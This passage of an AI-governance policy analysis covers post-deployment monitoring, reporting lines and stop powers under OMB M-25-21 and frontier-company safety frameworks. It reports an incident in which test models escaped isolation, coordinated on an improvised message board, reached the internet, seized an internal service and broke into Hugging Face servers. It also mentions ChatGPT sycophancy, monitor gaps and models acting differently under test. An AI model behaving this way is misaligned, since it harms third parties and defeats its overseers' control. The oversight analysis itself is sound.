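A system can also perform much worse in use than its earlier evaluation suggested, even if it has not changed. In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 27,697 patients.

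They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert setting Epic recommended, the model identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

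Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Results also varied between studies, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore couldn't have used figures from Epic or another hospital to learn how well the model worked on its own patients.

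Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original there. Each health system kept the old version running silently after switching, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. An agency could do this whenever its fraud vendor issues a new version, and ask examiners to check only the claims on which the two versions disagree.

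The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 at one health system and 37 at another. At those settings, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

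Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants. The team reweighted the training data, after which the gap mostly disappeared and accuracy improved by 20 percent in internal tests, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

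The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. Instead, investigations increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the original bias.

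Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging people too low. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

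The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year of testing, but admitted that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. This was reasonable because the model had failed at its main purpose as well as on fairness. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

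The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, so the city could no longer compare its results with theirs. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Any agency running a pilot should keep sending some cases through the old process. Otherwise it can't tell whether a poor result comes from the tool or from an unusual group of applicants.

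### From a measurement to an action

NIST's workshop participants said it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had detected an anomaly. An agency should settle this before deployment. For the fraud tool, its plan might look like this:

| Step | What the agency writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of honest claims that the tool flags, from a random weekly sample |
| Baseline | 5 percent, from a trial before release that used the same checking procedure |
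| Alarm threshold | 64 or more wrongful flags in 1,000 honest claims |
| Named owner | One manager, and a deputy for absences |
| Deadline | Two working days to limit the harm and ten to find the cause |
| Action | Fix, restrict, roll back or stop |

After acting, the agency samples again to see whether the rate has fallen. It sets a new baseline if the tool or the claims have permanently changed.

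The baseline is easy to get wrong. If examiners mistakenly confirm fraud in a tenth of the honest claims they check, they will record a wrongful-flag rate of about 4.5 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. This does little harm if the examiners worked the same way in the trial. But if expert investigators set the baseline and overworked examiners do the later checks, a real rise could look like no change.

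One measure is rarely enough. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The wrongful-flag rate covers only functionality. To cover the others, the agency might also track failed connections, how often examiners accept a flag after only a glance, attempts to trick the tool, missed legal deadlines, and the number of claimants who lose their homes while waiting. Human factors came up proportionally more often among workshop participants than in the published literature, which suggests researchers may be paying them too little attention.

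A measure can even improve as a system gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-release tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

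OpenAI's response was much better than its review. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could act quickly because the previous version was ready to use.

The right action for the fraud tool depends on the cause. If the new claim form is responsible, restoring the previous version won't help, and the agency would have to correct the form or change how the tool reads it. Meanwhile, it could keep paying people whose claims the tool flags, or use the stricter setting that wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest claims. If the manager misses the two-day deadline, the stricter setting should take effect automatically so the faulty tool doesn't keep running unchanged.

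OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level" until it complies. OMB doesn't define that level, so the agency has to choose a number. For example, the agency might stop using the tool if the wrongful-flag rate stays above 8 percent for two weeks. The plan must also cover what happens after the tool is switched off, because examiners will go back to relying on tips and referrals, which find fewer frauds.

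A rise to 7 percent wouldn't by itself breach the separate rule that agencies must stop uses that don't follow the minimum practices. But an agency that never looked for such a rise, or found it and did nothing, would not be following the monitoring practice. OMB requires monitoring only "where feasible", so an agency has some room to argue that monitoring wasn't feasible, but not much when it already has the claims, the flags and the examiners' findings.

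An official with doubts about a tool may also be more willing to accept a weak review if someone promises that the agency will monitor the tool closely. But monitoring detects harm only after it has started. Even with the larger sample, the tool would wrongly flag an average of about 50 extra people before the alarm went off, and more while the agency looked for the cause. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a request for documents. If it can lead to an eviction, the agency needs to fix the problem before release, because monitoring will not restore people's homes.

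## Who reports to whom, and who can stop a release

A review or a monitoring alarm has no effect until someone acts on it, and the person who finds a problem usually can't fix it alone. They need a reporting line, a route to someone with the power to delay, change or stop a deployment. An organisation can have a formal reporting line and still go ahead with a deployment its own staff have warned about.

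### Four powers

Suppose the independent reviewer of the fraud tool notices that three examiners can't keep up with its flags. What the reviewer can do about it depends on four powers, which people often confuse:

- seeing the evidence, including raw test results and staffing plans as well as the project team's summary
- objecting in writing, so that nobody can later claim the problem was unknown
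- getting an answer, which means that the team must either fix the problem or explain why it won't
- stopping the release until someone has settled the matter

A reviewer who can only examine the evidence and object cannot stop a tool's release, however strong the objection.

Getting an answer is probably the most undervalued of the four. It takes the team an hour or two and leaves a record that other people can judge. They can check a commitment such as "We will hire four more examiners by June", while an answer such as "We are comfortable with the operational risk" suggests that the team has no plan.

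The power to stop a release is the strongest of the four, but it is useless to someone who never sees the evidence. A deputy secretary can halt almost any project in the department, but has no reason to halt this one if nobody tells them about the examiners. Different people can hold the four powers, as they do in the federal government, but only if each person passes findings on to the next.

### The federal chain

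In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget divides the powers among five people or bodies.

| | See the evidence | Object in writing | Get an answer | Stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Sees the impact assessment, with no stated right to the data behind it | Yes | No | No |
| Official accepting the risk | Sees the assessment and the reviewer's comments | Can refuse to sign | Can insist on one before signing | Yes, by not signing |
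| Chief AI officer | Tracks high-impact uses centrally | Not specified | Can ask, as overseer of compliance | Yes if the use breaks the rules, otherwise unclear |
| AI governance board | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though its chair can usually give the order |
| OMB | Receives waivers, and other records on request | Not specified | Can require agencies to report | No stated power over a single use |

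The reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk, so a project manager can't lawfully withhold them. This is the best feature of the reporting chain. But the reviewer only has to be outside the development team, so the head of the benefits programme could supervise the project team, the reviewer and that official.

An official's refusal to sign should stop the deployment, because an agency can't complete the assessment without a signature. However, M-25-21 doesn't prevent the team from asking a more agreeable official to sign. Agencies could close this gap with a rule that only someone more senior can overturn a refusal.

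The chief AI officer sets up the independent review process, oversees compliance and shares responsibility for ending uses that don't follow the minimum practices. This arrangement is better at catching missing paperwork than bad judgement. If the fraud team completes all seven practices and an official knowingly accepts 495 wrongful refusals a year, the use complies with the memorandum, and the chief AI officer has no clear veto. An agency may also give the chief AI officer's job to its chief information officer, whose own staff may have built the tool.

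Only the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members include people responsible for budgets, cybersecurity, legal advice, privacy and civil rights, so officials who want a tool sit with officials responsible for examining its risks. But OMB doesn't require the board to read reviewers' comments or rule on individual use cases, so a dispute about the fraud tool will reach the board only if someone raises it there.

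OMB's role here is mostly to check agencies' records. It can ask for proof that an agency has implemented the practices, but it doesn't approve each use.

Information security has a separate approval chain. An official must authorise a federal information system before it operates, and OMB notes that accepting the risk of an AI use doesn't replace this authorisation. The official could block a fraud-detection tool for exposing claimants' files, but probably not for flagging the wrong people.

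### The argument for a separate line

The usual argument for independent reporting is that a finding matters only if it reaches someone able to act on it, and people responsible for a release schedule tend to discount bad news. Reviewers should therefore report to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

A finding must reach someone able to act on it, and long reporting chains make this less likely. If a warning has to pass through three managers and each passes it on 80 percent of the time, it arrives only 51 percent of the time. Adding a separate route that works half the time raises the chance to 76 percent, provided the two routes fail independently, which they won't if both end at the same executive.

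An official reporting route can also work worse than an informal one. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. According to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the report sat in OpenAI's official programme until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, but few people who find a problem have such contacts.

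Access to senior leaders and the board isn't enough either. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff raised concerns with both about how the company protects its secrets. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The account relies on five unnamed people and concerns leaks to outsiders, not unsafe models, but it still casts serious doubt on whether a direct line to the board is sufficient.

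The claim about schedules doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. It makes sense to delay a release for a check when:

p × H > D

Here p is the probability that the reviewer is right, H is the harm the check would prevent, and D is the cost of the delay. With enough examiners, the fraud tool's net gain is about $1.4 million a year, so a month's delay costs roughly $120,000. Suppose the reviewer suspects a fault that, if real, would do $2 million of harm, $200,000 of it to the programme's budget and the rest to claimants.

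| Who decides | Harm they count | Cost of delay they count | They delay if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office, looking at its own budget | $200,000 | $120,000 | 60% |
| Someone counting everybody's losses | $2 million | $120,000 | 6% |
| Reviewer whom nobody judges on savings | $2 million | $0 | 0% |

If the fault has a 30 percent chance of being real, the programme office will release the tool when it should wait. The office could assess the evidence perfectly and still make this mistake, because others would bear most of the losses.

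The table also shows a gap in the argument. Taking the decision away from the person responsible for the schedule helps only if whoever makes it instead has better incentives, and a reviewer who is unaffected by delay would stop everything. The argument therefore supports giving reviewers a separate supervisor and a right to an answer much more strongly than it supports giving them a veto.

A company's safety team may report to a different vice-president from the product team, but both vice-presidents usually report to the same chief executive, who cares about the release date.

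### The case for letting the owner decide

OMB, by contrast, tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" identify, reduce and accept risk. It encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. OMB presents this as a way to act quickly with enough guardrails.

There is a good case for letting the head of the fraud unit decide whether to release the unit's tool. The unit's head knows that claims double in January, that the examiners distrust the tool's scores for self-employed people, and that the old claim form is still circulating. A reviewer from headquarters may know none of this. The unit's head will also have to deal with the consequences of the decision. If someone outside the unit can veto the tool, the unit's head may stop looking for problems and leave them to the reviewer.

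Senior officials also have limited time. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact AI uses in April 2026. If a deputy secretary spent four hours on each assessment, reading them all would take nine working weeks. The deputy secretary would more likely sign many at once without reading them closely, which is a weaker check than approval by a junior official who understands the tool.

The owner still has an incentive to release the system, despite their knowledge and accountability. Being accountable for the mission may even strengthen that incentive if the agency measures success by the number of frauds found. The owner is likely to be blamed for a missed launch this month, but evidence of wrongful refusals may take a year to appear, and the owner may have another job by then.

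Agencies could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by letting the mission owner decide and having the reviewer report to someone outside the programme. Any disagreement they couldn't resolve would go automatically to a more senior official. If they couldn't agree on one use in ten, the deputy secretary at Veterans Affairs would have nine files to read instead of 90. M-25-21 allows this arrangement but doesn't require it.

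### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have dealt with the same problem for longer, because a bad model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covered the quantitative models banks use for tasks such as valuing investments and estimating losses on loans.

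The guidance asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It said that effective challenge depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives if they are separate from the model's developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving the model. They need enough technical skill to find its mistakes. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers.

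M-25-21 covers only part of one of these conditions, the reviewer's separation from the developers. An agency could comply and still appoint a junior reviewer who has never used a fraud model and whose next promotion depends on the head of the fraud unit.

The bank regulators were also flexible about independence. They accepted that developers and users might do some of the validation work, as long as someone independent reviewed it critically. But they wanted the independent staff to be able to escalate their findings and control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use, so between them these staff would have all four powers.

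Reviewers don't always use the powers they have. JPMorgan Chase had a separate group to review its models when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) found that the group had approved a new risk model that January despite signs of operational flaws. The new model roughly halved the traders' reported risk. Although the reviewers didn't work for the traders, pressure to meet the traders' deadline may have led them to hurry and overlook the flaws.

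### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett's 2023 paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* applies another common corporate model to AI companies. The people who build and run the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They set standards, advise the first line and check its work, and they usually report to senior management. Internal auditors are the third line, and they report to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

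The project team would test the fraud tool, and a risk office would check that the tests used the agency's own claims. An auditor would then look at ten recent projects to see whether the risk office had ever made anyone change anything. This last check is the most useful, and reviewers will never make it if they examine only one assessment at a time.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. The point about the board is the strongest, because directors who hear about safety only from the chief executive can't easily tell whether what they hear is accurate.

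The three lines structure is weaker on expertise. An internal auditor can confirm that a company ran all its planned tests, but may not know whether they were the right tests for a new kind of AI model. The structure also did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, though many banks had it in place. When several groups check the same risk, each may assume another has looked at it properly.

### The four layers of the White House accord

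On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
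2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. The counterparts in the federal government are looser.

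| Layer in the accord | Three lines of defence | Nearest federal counterpart | OpenAI in the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | An agency's own testing and monitoring | Monitoring of many training runs, but not of every internal test |
| Internal checking team | Second line, or third if it reports to the board | Independent reviewer | Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to leadership |
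| External auditor | None | Inspector general or GAO | METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, after an incident |
| Independent board committee | Receives the third line's reports | None; the governance board consists of agency officials | Safety and Security Committee |

The accord is better than M-25-21 at getting reviewers an answer. Federal reviewers have no guarantee that anyone will respond to their comments, while the accord calls for the company to fix the problems and for people outside management to make sure it does. The committee also hears directly from the checking team and the auditor, so it doesn't have to rely only on the chief executive for information.

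None of the four layers explicitly gives anyone the power to stop a release. A committee that must ensure the company fixes a problem might infer that it has this power, but a chief executive could reply that the fix will arrive in the next version. The word "independent" is also open to interpretation. It could cover an auditor that gets most of its income from the company, or an internal team that checks the controls while reporting to the executive in charge of the launch. The accord also lets companies decide how serious a finding must be to go to the committee and how quickly it must get there, details that matter most in an emergency.

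The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could produce the missing definitions, but a signatory can ignore those definitions without breaking any law.

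### The warnings at OpenAI

On the day of the signing, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to 凤凰网, the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

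In July 2026, without any person telling them to, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that accompanied it describe several earlier signs.

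| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
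| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | Began stopping tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw the behaviour and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

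Responders had already connected the message board to a test on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders dealing with the outage eight days later did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. The leaders could stop the tests and briefly did, but they restarted them without having the evidence that other employees had already seen. The models regained internet access the day after the tests resumed.

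OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that, with hindsight, it should have responded earlier to some of the signs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes reports seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and recognises that it needs to move faster. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* instructs managers to escalate concerns promptly and commits the company to protecting employees who raise them in good faith. Staff have also had an anonymous line since April 2024.

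None of this would have helped the two employees much, because they had already objected in writing, reached the top executives, and received an answer of sorts. They lacked someone with no responsibility for the release date who could decide whether that answer was good enough.

### Which reporting line would have helped

OpenAI already had an independent board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, before the break-in. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. But the break-in happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the power to delay releases didn't help.

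A committee would also have been too slow for most of the warnings. If it met every three months, the chance of a meeting in the 14 days between the June alert and the break-in would be only about 15 percent. The chance of one in the six weeks after the first sighting in May would be about even. Members could hold an emergency meeting, but only if someone recognised the emergency.

The on-call staff were in the best position to act in June, and a better rule might have changed their decision. They apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule staff should have paused the test.

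That depends on the alert counting as severe. If the company had classed it as routine, the 30-minute rule wouldn't have applied, and the staff could have made the same choice. A pause would also have achieved little if OpenAI had resumed the test two days later without understanding the cause, as it did in July. The company says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart rule may be more important, and it should require whoever approves a restart to see every earlier alert from the same test.

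A separate checking team would have been most useful before the incident. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't run those monitors on the tests involved. A separate team could have found the gap in an afternoon by comparing a list of all tests with a list of monitored ones. An outside auditor could also have found it, though perhaps not until the next annual visit.

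This gap also makes the two employees' warning look more important. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The published accounts don't establish that the employees asked for this kind of monitoring, but the employees did complain about poor monitoring of tests, which turned out to be one of the causes of the incident.

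Their warning, unlike the June alert, came months in advance, so a board committee would have had time to consider it. It could have gone there under a simple rule that sends a safety objection to the committee whenever an executive answers it by citing the schedule. The committee might have sided with the executives, and the experience of the staff who had taken security concerns to the board is discouraging. But someone who wasn't trying to meet the deadline would have had to take responsibility for the decision.

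### OpenAI after the incident

OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, and in late September it suspended training of its most advanced models when new safeguards failed to keep one of them off the internet. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. This is the company's clearest recent example of an internal objection stopping a release. But the announcement came the day before the accord, after the damage at Hugging Face and during intense public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a similar objection at a calmer time.

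The company's treatment of its safety staff has been more contentious. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that one employee who resigned around that time argued that a culture of rapid development makes failures more likely. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports OpenAI's defense of the dismissals.

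The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed OpenAI's rules at the time on working with outsiders. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory bodies, they argue that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access.

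The public record doesn't show who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI must be able to protect confidential information, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule like anyone else. But the request for written rules is reasonable whichever account is correct. The behaviour in May became known because an internal team noticed it, and a team that is unsure what it may report, or to whom, is less likely to report what it notices next.

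## How far the tools fit companies that build AI

A company that has just trained a frontier model can't know most of the ways people will use it, whereas a benefits agency that buys a fraud tool knows what the tool is for and whose claims it will score. The company also writes its own rules about who must approve a release. Parts of the federal procedure still suit it, especially for the work its own staff do with the model.

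### Borrowing and resemblance

Federal rules apply to frontier companies mainly through the terms of their sales to agencies. The White House accord of September 2026 has also had some influence on them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord while announcing that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would work inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presented its outside assessments as fulfilling the accord.

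There is no clear public case of a frontier company adopting the M-25-21 procedure for its own releases. Company safety frameworks resemble it in having written assessments and a named decision-maker, but the dates make copying unlikely. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, two months before OMB released the first draft of M-24-10. OpenAI (2025) dates its own to December 2023, after the draft but more than three months before the final memo.

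Anthropic has acknowledged a different model. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company compared METR's placement to that of the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks.

### What the company frameworks ask

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. All three documents start from a short list of possible catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

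| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No review of each use | No review of each use | No review of each use |
| Impact | A Risk Report on capabilities, threats and safeguards | Tests for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement dangers | Tests for "critical capability levels" in misuse and AI research |
| Retesting | A new Risk Report every three to six months | After significant changes in capability or deployment | Repeated tests meant to give early warning of a dangerous level |
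| Sign-off | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group, with a board committee able to overrule | A corporate governance body that reviews the safety case |

These frameworks address a model's purpose least well. An agency must compare its AI with the way staff work now, but none of the frameworks requires a similar comparison for a model's future uses. They also contain little about ordinary harms, such as a wrongly refused benefit, which could affect many people even if no catastrophe ever happens.

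The frameworks handle retesting better than OMB's guidance because they set a fixed interval in months, while OMB requires "periodic" review. They give sign-off to senior people with the authority to stop a release. But those people also run the business, so they face the same conflict over deadlines as a programme office.

A threshold doesn't remove the need for judgement either. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that view 113 days after 15 July, a delay that makes the threshold less useful as an early warning.

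### A model without a list of uses

OMB's guidance has agencies review AI one use case at a time, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its use cases. One customer may use it to screen benefit claims while another asks it for recipes. The developer also doesn't know how common fraud is among each customer's cases, so it can't say what share of the model's fraud flags would be right. If the developer tests only for catastrophic harms, customers who know much less about the model are left to judge the ordinary ones.

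The developer and the customer could divide the assessment between them, because neither could work out alone what share of the model's flags would be right. The developer would publish how often the model catches fraud, how often it wrongly flags honest claims, and which kinds of claim it was tested on. The customer would add its own base rate, the share of its claims that are fraudulent. With the fraud tool's figures, 15 percent of flags are right if 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, and 67 percent are right if 10 percent are.

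This doesn't help with uses that nobody expected. A developer can look for those in a sample of conversations, with privacy protections, and write an assessment for any use that becomes common. If it reads 10,000 conversations a week, a use that accounts for one conversation in 1,000 will appear about ten times, but one that accounts for one in 100,000 will be missing from the sample about nine weeks in ten. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch uses that are rare but dangerous, such as planning an attack.

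That is a good reason for companies to begin by testing for dangerous capabilities. They can check whether a model could help with an attack without knowing whether anyone has asked it to. But capability tests are not a complete impact assessment, since a model can pass all of them and still be unfit to judge benefit claims.

### Internal use as deployment

A developer's staff use a new model before the public does, sometimes for months. They have it write code, run experiments and test other models. If the review happens just before release, this internal use goes unreviewed.

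In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is insufficient. Some of the worst risks may arise inside the company building the model, for example if a model interferes with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on that company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo adds that final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. This is right, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

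The federal procedure fits internal use surprisingly well. An agency's own staff are usually the ones operating its AI, so M-25-21 already treats internal use as deployment. A developer can also list its internal uses, which it can't do for the public's. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write and run the code that trains its next model. The seven elements of an assessment would produce questions like these:

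- How much faster is the agent than the engineers working without it?
- Could it change the training data, delete a run or reach the internet?
- Which new permission would require a fresh assessment?
- Who outside the team has looked for gaps, and who accepts what remains?

The main objection is that reviews would greatly slow research. Training produces many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and nobody could write an assessment for each. OMB itself excludes most basic and applied research. A developer could avoid much of the delay by matching the depth of review to what the model is allowed to do. A checkpoint that only answers questions in a sealed environment would need just a short record, but the same checkpoint with passwords and a network connection would need a full assessment before anyone switched it on, and another before all staff could use it.

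Outsiders have begun to examine this stage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. This revealed several new vulnerabilities that an agency reviewer who only read the paperwork would probably have missed.

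Reviews of internal use may also go out of date faster than they used to. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, according to a letter from the company to a British parliamentary committee (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work, but with substantial uncertainty. If that pace holds, a six-month-old assessment of such tasks would be about as out of date as a year-old one was before.

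### No equivalent of OMB

An agency that waives an independent review must tell OMB within 30 days, while a company that skips a step in its own framework has broken a promise to the public, which it can avoid by changing the framework first. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and removed its earlier commitment to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company may have had good reasons, but it didn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

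OMB doesn't approve individual AI uses and has no stated power to stop one, so a frontier company with an active board committee may face closer supervision than an agency does. But the company has no one outside it who writes the minimum rules and can demand its records.

A board committee can't provide fully independent oversight, because it is part of the company. Outside assessors can check records but have no power to set rules, and legislators, who do, seldom know what to look for. A workable solution probably needs both a law requiring the company to follow its framework and report changes, and assessors with enough access to tell whether it has done so.

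### Competition on release dates

An AI developer can lose customers if it delays a release, while a benefits office keeps its claimants even if its fraud tool arrives a month late. That risk makes every delay more expensive for the developer and every doubtful test result easier to explain away.

Suppose two companies each have a model ready to release. A company that waits 30 days for a further check while the other releases loses $200 million in sales. If both wait, each loses only $20 million, because customers have no rival model to switch to. Releasing a model with a hidden fault would cost a company $400 million. A company acting alone would therefore wait only if it thought a fault was more than 50 percent likely, but that threshold falls to 5 percent if both companies wait.

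OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI was open about the competitive pressure, but the clause also means that the least careful company could lower the standard for the others.

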